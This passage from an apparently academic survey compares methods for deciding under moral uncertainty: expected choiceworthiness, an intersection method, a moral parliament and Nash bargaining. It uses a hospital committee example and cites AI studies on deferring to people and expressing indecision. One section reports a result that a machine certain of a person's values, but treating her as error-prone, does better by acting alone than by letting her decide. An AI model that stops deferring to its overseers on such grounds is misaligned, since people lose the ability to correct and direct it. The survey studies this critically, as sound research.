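Eckersley also considers giving the system a probability that one outcome is better than another, and finds this more flexible. A system with only a partial ordering can't choose between unranked options, but one with probabilities can draw at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best. Or it can take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and request supervision if not. The impossibility results still apply. Every complete ordering violates at least one of the n principles in a cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/n or more.

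The extra flexibility depends on information that the committee may not have. If it treats all rates from 0.5 to 2 as equally likely, the chance that A is better than C is 50%. If it instead treats halving and doubling as equally large errors and spreads the probability evenly by ratio, so that a rate between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2, the chance rises to 66%. With a required margin of 20 percentage points, the system asks for help in the first case and picks A in the second. The plans are the same in both cases, and the committee has no obvious reason to prefer one distribution over the other.

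### Learning from people who can't decide

Many AI systems get their objectives from human choices. People pick the better of two answers or actions, and a model learns to predict their picks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows what goes wrong when a person finds the options incomparable but has no way to say so.

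In this model, the person cares about two things and has no fixed exchange rate between them. When forced to choose, she uses a weighting that varies from one occasion to the next. For example, a doctor's weight on theory 1 might average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining weight would go to theory 2. She picks A over C whenever her weight on theory 1 exceeds 6/11, which happens about 71% of the time. She always picks A over D, because no weighting favours D.

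A system that assumes she has a single scale of value will treat her reversals over A and C as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her choices look like those of someone with noisy judgement, with more noise where the two considerations conflict. In their framework, a machine that is certain of what a person wants, but treats her as prone to error, does better by acting alone than by letting her decide. So a machine can stop deferring to a reasonable person just because she was made to choose between options she couldn't rank.

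They conclude that people should be able to report that two options are incomparable. They expect a system that learns several scales of value to be less certain and to defer more often. The result depends on one model of forced choice, though they note that other mechanisms have similar effects. The worst outcome also requires the machine to be certain of the person's values, since a machine with some doubt may still defer to her.

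There is evidence that people use such an option when they have one, and that language models mostly don't. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine models on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The 14 pairs of patients varied in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, with nine pairs differing in only one attribute and five in several. Each model judged every pair 60 times.

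Without an option to abstain, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority's choice. For the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This measures disagreement between people more than any one person's hesitation, so the team added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most scenarios, and the models used it significantly less. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

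The team also trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on later decisions by the same people. With the coin flip available, the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 45.2% of the decisions correctly before training and 65.8% after, about as well as a simple neural network trained on the same data. None of the four had expressed indecision before training. Afterwards they did so often, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive.

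These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. A coin flip is also an ambiguous answer, since people may choose it because the patients seem equal or incomparable, or to avoid deciding who lives. Still, the misplaced indecision is a warning for anyone who wants a model to ask for help in hard cases, because training it to hesitate as often as people do doesn't teach it when to hesitate. The intersection method has an advantage here because the scores and the admissible range determine which pairs are unranked, and anyone can check the calculation.

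### When to call in a person

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes that machines should report hard choices as a separate kind of result and pass them to people. She explains these cases by a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal, rather than by gaps in a ranking. Options on a par differ greatly in kind, each is better in some respects, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. They can therefore be compared, and a choice between them can be rational, which she thinks would be impossible if they were incomparable.

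Sen's formula can't distinguish parity from a gap, since in both cases the weighted sum is positive at some weightings and negative at others. Sen would let the hospital take either maximal plan, but Chang holds that the merits of the options never justify a coin flip over something like a child's foster placement or a prison sentence. People can instead commit to one option, which she believes gives it new value. They can also drift into an option, choosing it for reasons but without committing to it.

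Chang's example is a hiring committee choosing between a productive candidate and a creative one. If the committee commits to productivity, the machine makes the smallest change to its weights that puts the productive candidate ahead, and applies the new weights to later applicants. If the committee drifts, the machine records the choice but still treats the pair as hard. In the hospital case, a commitment to fairness would raise the lowest admissible rate from 0.5 to 1.25, just enough to rank C above A. This would also stop the money pump. But it conflicts with the advice to settle the limits before seeing which plan they favour, and seems defensible only if the committee records the new limit as its own decision, not as a discovery about the true rate. Chang adds that the committee must actually make the commitment. A machine that adjusts itself to a correct prediction of what the committee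 would say is out of line with the committee's actual values.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) proposes a way to flag these cases. An agent would contain several reward models, each scoring options with slightly different weights. If they all score the same option highest, the agent takes it, and if they conflict, it treats the choice as hard. For pairs of options, this is effectively the intersection method. For longer lists, it is closer to Levi's rule, because no model would rank F first. The spread of weights also matters, because an agent with models only at rates of 0.5 and 2 would miss the plan scoring 9 and 3, which ranks first only at rates in between. Wang presents the design as a concept, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

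The larger burden is the time people spend on referrals. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and each referral takes ten minutes. If 5% of the decisions are unranked, the referrals fill one person's working day. At 30% they take 50 hours, and six people would struggle to keep up. Tired reviewers may also start approving whichever option appears first on the screen, without exercising the judgement the hospital is paying them for. Chang concedes that her approach may be too inefficient for some uses, but suggests that AI shouldn't be making the decisions in a field full of hard choices anyway.

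Wang points out that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous, and expects the same problem in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Some hard choices are unimportant, such as Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where picking arbitrarily seems fine.

One way to reduce the burden of referring decisions to people is to refer policies instead of individual cases. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules and identified those where doing better on one goal meant doing worse on another. Officials choose among these rules, and the chosen rule then ranks the candidates automatically whenever an organ arrives. Likewise, the committee considering the hospital's four plans has to choose between A and C only once, not for each patient.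 The approach also suits driving, because engineers and regulators can debate the trade-off between speed and risk months before any car has to make it.

For cases that remain unranked, the system can compare the burden of asking with the most it could lose by guessing. Between A and C, that loss is 1.8 points at either end of the range. If it were only 0.02, the system could pick at random and log the choice, provided it checks the log before accepting the next trade.

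## Comparison with expected choiceworthiness and the moral parliament

If the hospital settled on a single exchange rate, it could rank all its plans and would not have to refer any choice to someone else or guess. Maximising expected choiceworthiness works this way. A second family of methods, based on an imagined parliament, uses no exchange rate.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The value the committee calculated for each plan, 0.6u₁ + 0.4su₂, is the plan's expected choiceworthiness. To maximise it, the committee fixes s and chooses the plan with the highest value. At s = 1 that plan is A, with 6.6 to C's 6.0. At s = 2 it is C, with 8.4 to A's 6.6.

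From best to worst, the order is A, C, D, B at the first rate and C, B, A, D at the second. Both orders rank A above D, C above D and C above B, and these are the three comparisons that the intersection method keeps when s runs from 0.5 to 2. Someone who wants to maximise expected choiceworthiness, and is sure that the right rate lies in that range, should therefore accept all three. The two methods differ only over the pairs that the intersection leaves unranked.

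A committee with probabilities for the rates can close those gaps by averaging. If all rates from 0.5 to 2 are equally likely, the average is 1.25, and A and C tie. If the committee spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate, the average is 1.08, and A scores higher than C, 6.6 to 6.2. These averages hold theory 1's units fixed. If the committee holds theory 2's units fixed, it must average 1/s instead, and A scores higher under the first distribution too.

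The best argument for expected choiceworthiness is that it treats moral doubt as we treat doubt about facts, by weighting what is at stake in each possibility by its probability. Critics reply that there is no exchange rate between different moral theories' units of value. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, answers that there sometimes is. He imagines Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. If both of her theories value pleasure equally and for the same reasons, a unit of pleasure can serve as their common unit.

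Tarsney also describes a case that comes close to Sen's partial comparability. Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of welfare. It may be unclear whether the second theory gives more weight to the worse-off than utilitarianism does, or less weight to the better-off. She can still say that it gives a unit of welfare for the worse-off between one and two times the weight that utilitarianism does. Tarsney says this settles many conflicts between her theories, though not all.

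Suppose Simone finds the theories equally likely and can give either 10 units of welfare to someone below the threshold or a larger amount to someone above it. With these invented numbers, the theories disagree whenever the larger amount is between 10 and 20. At every admissible rate, expected choiceworthiness favours the worse-off person if that amount is below 13.3 and the better-off person if it is above 15. Her options are unranked only when the amount is between 13.3 and 15.

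For theories with no shared content, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean). In the hospital example, the variances are 15.5 for theory 1 and 18 for theory 2. The square root of their ratio gives s = 0.93, and A wins 6.6 to 5.8. MacAskill and colleagues present the rescaling as a fair way to decide when there is no true rate to estimate.

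Variance normalization aims to give each theory "equal say" for a given credence. Sen objected to an earlier scheme, which sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1, because other schemes are just as symmetrical. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and add that equal ranges can give some theories far too much influence. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that divides all acts into permitted and forbidden, and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range over all possible choices, a lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, and Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Variance does better because it also depends on the scores of all the options in between. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that a theory with identical scores for every option has no influence on the choice,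 and cite a proof by Owen Cotton-Barratt that the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that state.

### The parliament and Nash bargaining

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, and then each votes for one option. They believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord stipulate this deception so that the delegates have a reason to compromise even with small groups, but an option with almost no support can't win by luck.

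The hospital's parliament would have 60 delegates for theory 1 and 40 for theory 2. Without a deal, they would expect a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, which is worth 6.6 on average under theory 1 and 4 under theory 2. C scores 6 under both, so theory 1's delegates would expect to do worse if everyone voted for C. But if between 12 and 33 delegates vote for A and the rest for C, neither side expects to do worse than without a deal, and C wins with at least 67 votes. If theory 1's delegates knew the real rule, they would have no reason to bargain, because their 60 votes are enough for A to win.

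Few negotiations are this easy to work out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. With credences as bargaining weights, it selects the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^0.6 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.4,

where d₁ and d₂ are the scores that the two theories would get if bargaining failed. This pair is called the disagreement point. Doubling a theory's scores multiplies every option's result by the same factor, so the formula needs no exchange rate.

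With (0, 0) as the disagreement point and no lotteries, C wins with a product of 6. Every other plan leaves one theory with no gain, so its product is 0. C would win even at 1% credence in theory 2, which in effect gives a veto to a theory the committee hardly believes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by allowing bargaining over lotteries. At the hospital's actual credences, the solution is then a 12% chance of A and an 88% chance of C. At 1% credence in theory 2, it is a 98% chance of A.

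The disagreement point is harder to justify. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there's no obvious fact about what would happen if it failed. They suggest several candidates, including each theory's lowest available score, a lottery between the theories' favourite options, and doing nothing. The point (0, 0) is the first of these. If failure meant keeping plan D, C would be ruled out because theory 1 scores it 6 against D's 7, and only A would improve on the status quo. If failure meant closing the unit, at scores of 0 and −5, A would beat C by 8.0 to 7.6, because a breakdown would now be worse according to theory 2. A committee that can't defend an exchange rate may find it just as hard to defend a disagreement point.

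### What each method needs

All the methods in the table use the committee's credences and scores. The last column gives the result for the hospital.

| Method | Further information | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | one exchange rate | A at s = 1, C at s = 2 |
| Equal variance | a full list of options, and a way to count them | A |
| Parliament | a forecast of the negotiation | C |
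| Nash bargaining, no lotteries | a disagreement point | C from (0, 0) |
| Intersection | a range of exchange rates | A or C |

The intersection method requires less than expected choiceworthiness, since anyone who can defend a single rate can also defend a range that contains it. The parliament appears to require the least. Newberry and Ord think it may be easier to use in practice than expected choiceworthiness, because people can imagine a debate more easily than they can assign numbers to moral theories. This is plausible for one person's private decisions, but an AI system would need the whole procedure specified, and Newberry and Ord admit that specifying an ideal parliament may be about as hard as specifying ideal government.

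### Compromise

Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 9) under two theories. The third seems clearly best, but a rule that ranks options only when both theories agree leaves all three maximal, because no option beats another under both theories. Limiting the exchange rate between the theories to a range from 0.5 to 2 solves this. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, (9, 9) has the highest expected choiceworthiness at every rate between 1/6 and 13.5, so it is optimal throughout that range. Nash bargaining with (0, 0) as the disagreement point also selects it.

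The methods disagree about worse compromises. If the third option scores only (4, 4), no exchange rate makes it best, and with s between 0.5 and 2 it ranks below (10, 0). Nash bargaining without lotteries still selects it. Newberry and Ord count such choices in the parliament's favour, because they find it intuitive to reject an extreme option that is barely acceptable under one of the theories. This intuition seems weaker if the decision-maker can toss a coin between the extremes, which scores 5 on average under each theory.

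Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a similar worry about their own proposal, Nash bargaining. James wants to split a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare because he has some credence in theories favouring each cause. If value rises linearly with spending, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Nash bargaining favours splitting the money, but it ranks a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget just as highly, and people who want to split usually wouldn't accept that. Under the intersection method, every split is maximal if the better cause depends on which admissible rate is used. James may then divide the money, but the method gives him no reason to prefer doing so.

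Bargaining also gives different answers depending on how one divides a problem. In another of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to homeless people. She gives equal credence to two theories. The first slightly favours killing the one person (by 1 point) and strongly favours the extinction work (by 19). The second strongly opposes the killing (by 19) and slightly favours giving to homeless people (by 1). If Jenny treats these as separate problems, then under Nash bargaining she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one problem, she should let the two die and fund the extinction work, which gives each theory its preferred option on the choice where it has more at stake.

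Expected choiceworthiness gives this second answer either way, and so does the intersection method with s between 0.5 and 2. But if the range for s extends below 1/19 and above 19, the intersection method leaves both separate choices unranked. Jenny could then kill the one and fund the homeless, which is worse under both theories than letting the two die and funding the extinction work. This is the same danger as in the money pump, except that the choices are simultaneous rather than successive.

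### Domination by extreme theories

Suppose theory 1 favours X over Y by 10 points, and theory 2 favours Y over X by 1,000,000. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, Y wins if 400,000s is more than 6, where s is the number of theory 1 points that one theory 2 point is worth. Y therefore wins for every s between 0.5 and 2, and the intersection method leaves the pair unranked only if the range for s extends below 0.000015. Uncertainty about the exchange rate thus offers almost no protection against a theory with enormous stakes unless the range of possible rates is also enormous. If the variances of the two theories' scores are equalised instead, X wins by 0.6 to 0.4, because with only two options each theory's preference then counts equally before weighting by credence.

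*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) defines a method as fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and actions one starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dictate the final ranking. The paper proves that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. In its example, a firefighting robot can save an expected two people in the room on its left or one person in plain view on its right. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.99, scores going left −1 and going right −2. A theory of strict duties, with credence 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are about −101 and −12, so the robot goes right. The intersection method would also send it right unless s, the factor that multiplies the strict-duties scores, could fall below 0.011.

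They propose two alternatives. The first discards each action's highest and lowest scores, up to a set amount of credence, before averaging. This stops extreme theories with no more credence than that amount from dominating the average. The second ranks actions by their credence-weighted median score. It is never fanatical, but it ignores all other theories once one has more than half the credence. In the hospital case, only theory 1 would count, so D would rank above C even though C is better at every admissible exchange rate. Both alternatives assume that the theories already share a scale, so the hospital case would still need an exchange rate.

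The parliament resists extreme theories because delegates who care more get no extra votes. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that its judgements can go in a circle. If three equally credible theories rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Nash bargaining is also not immune to extreme theories. Suppose theory 2 has 1% credence, and a breakdown would be no worse for it than losing the argument. If a breakdown would be 1,000 times as bad for theory 1 as giving way, the bargain selects exactly the outcome theory 2 ranks highest.

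It's also unclear that domination is always a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that someone nearly certain that only consequences matter may still be right to refuse to kill for a slightly better result. A sensible user of the intersection method would check whether theory 2 deserves a score of 1,000,000 and a credence of 0.4. Extending the range down to 0.000015 just to keep X from being ruled out would leave most other choices unranked too.

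### Adding options

With a fixed exchange rate, adding a new option never changes how expected choiceworthiness ranks the old ones. The same is true of the intersection method with a fixed range of rates, since each comparison uses only the two options being compared. However, a new option can remove an old one from the maximal list.

Equal variance doesn't guarantee this. Suppose someone proposes plan G, which scores −10 for benefit and 0 for fairness. Nobody would choose it, but adding it widens the spread of theory 1's scores, which raises s from 0.93 to 1.77 and puts C ahead of A by 7.9 to 6.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option dominates. This excludes G, but not a plan that scores −30 for benefit and 11 for fairness, which is the fairest of all and disastrous for patients. If that plan replaces D and G on the list, s is 3.7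 and B wins.

MacAskill and colleagues considered equalising the variance over all conceivable options instead, so that the rate would not depend on which options are listed. They tentatively rejected this, partly because nobody could calculate that variance. They did solve a related problem, which is that counting one option as two changes the variance. Their solution gives each option a size, which is divided among its versions if the option is split.

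Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran into the same problem in an early attempt to build these ideas into AI agents. They trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. The agents had to weigh a theory that counts all harms against one that counts only harms the agent causes. Agents using equal variance took account of the number of lives at stake and found compromises. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm very many people, the agents never took it, but in many situations they stopped diverting the trolley. The new action had increased the variance of the first theory's scores the most, which reduced that theory's influence on every other choice.

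Their other method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and each theory learns to spend its votes in competition with the other. It is not the same as Nash bargaining. The doomsday action had no effect on these agents. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always prevailed, however many lives were at stake, and the agents almost never chose a compromise. When the agents faced two trolley problems in a row, the theories began to save votes for the more important one. The environments were tiny, but plan G shows that the weakness of equal variance follows from the arithmetic and would persist in a larger system.

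The outcome of Newberry and Ord's parliament depends on the list of plans in a different way. If the hospital first removes B and D, which the intersection method ranks below other plans, theory 2's delegates can no longer threaten to vote for B. The delegates then have nothing to trade, and A beats C by 60 votes to 40, whereas C won when B was available. A hospital that used the parliament to choose between its maximal plans would therefore determine the result by deciding which plans the delegates may vote for.

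Giving each option its own credences can cause a more serious problem than adding an option, because it can violate the weak Pareto principle by ranking an option below one that is worse under every theory. Szabo and Modgil prove this under two conditions. First, if at least one theory's score for action a is higher than at least one theory's score for action b, some credences must rank a above b. Second, whatever credences are chosen for each action, some context must produce them from the starting credences. Expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition, and both adjustment rules they study meet the second.

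In their example, one room scores 1 and 4 under two versions of utilitarianism, and another scores 0 and 3. The first room is better under both versions. But its expected value is 2.2, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, while the second room's is 2.61, with credences of 0.13 and 0.87. The second room comes out higher because most of its credence is in the version that gives both rooms higher scores. If the same positive weights were used for both rooms, the first would always have the higher expected value.

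### Avoiding the decision or concealing it

A defender of expected choiceworthiness can say that the intersection method gives no answer on the choice the committee needs help with, which is whether to run A or C. The committee hardly needed a theory to learn that A is better than D. The defender can add that A has the higher value only at rates below 1.25 and C only at rates above, so whichever plan the hospital runs, it will act as if it had chosen a rate, and it might as well choose one openly.

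The reply is that a single number hides the choice of exchange rate. Plan A ranks first because somebody set the rate at 1 instead of 1.3, but "Plan A maximises expected choiceworthiness" sounds as if calculation alone had settled the matter. A disagreement point or a list of options can hide the same choice even better, since neither looks like a moral judgement. The intersection method separates the comparisons that hold at every admissible rate from the one that the hospital has to settle in some other way. Running A doesn't commit the hospital to a rate below 1.25, because it may have chosen A by drawing lots.

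The objection succeeds if the committee can defend a particular rate, for example because its theories share content as Clara's do. Reporting only a range would then discard information that patients are entitled to have the committee use. If the committee cannot defend a particular rate, the reply seems stronger, provided the hospital publishes both the range and its reasons for the final choice. If the hospital publishes only the chosen plan, using a range from 1.3 to 2 hides the decision in favour of C as much as using a single number would.
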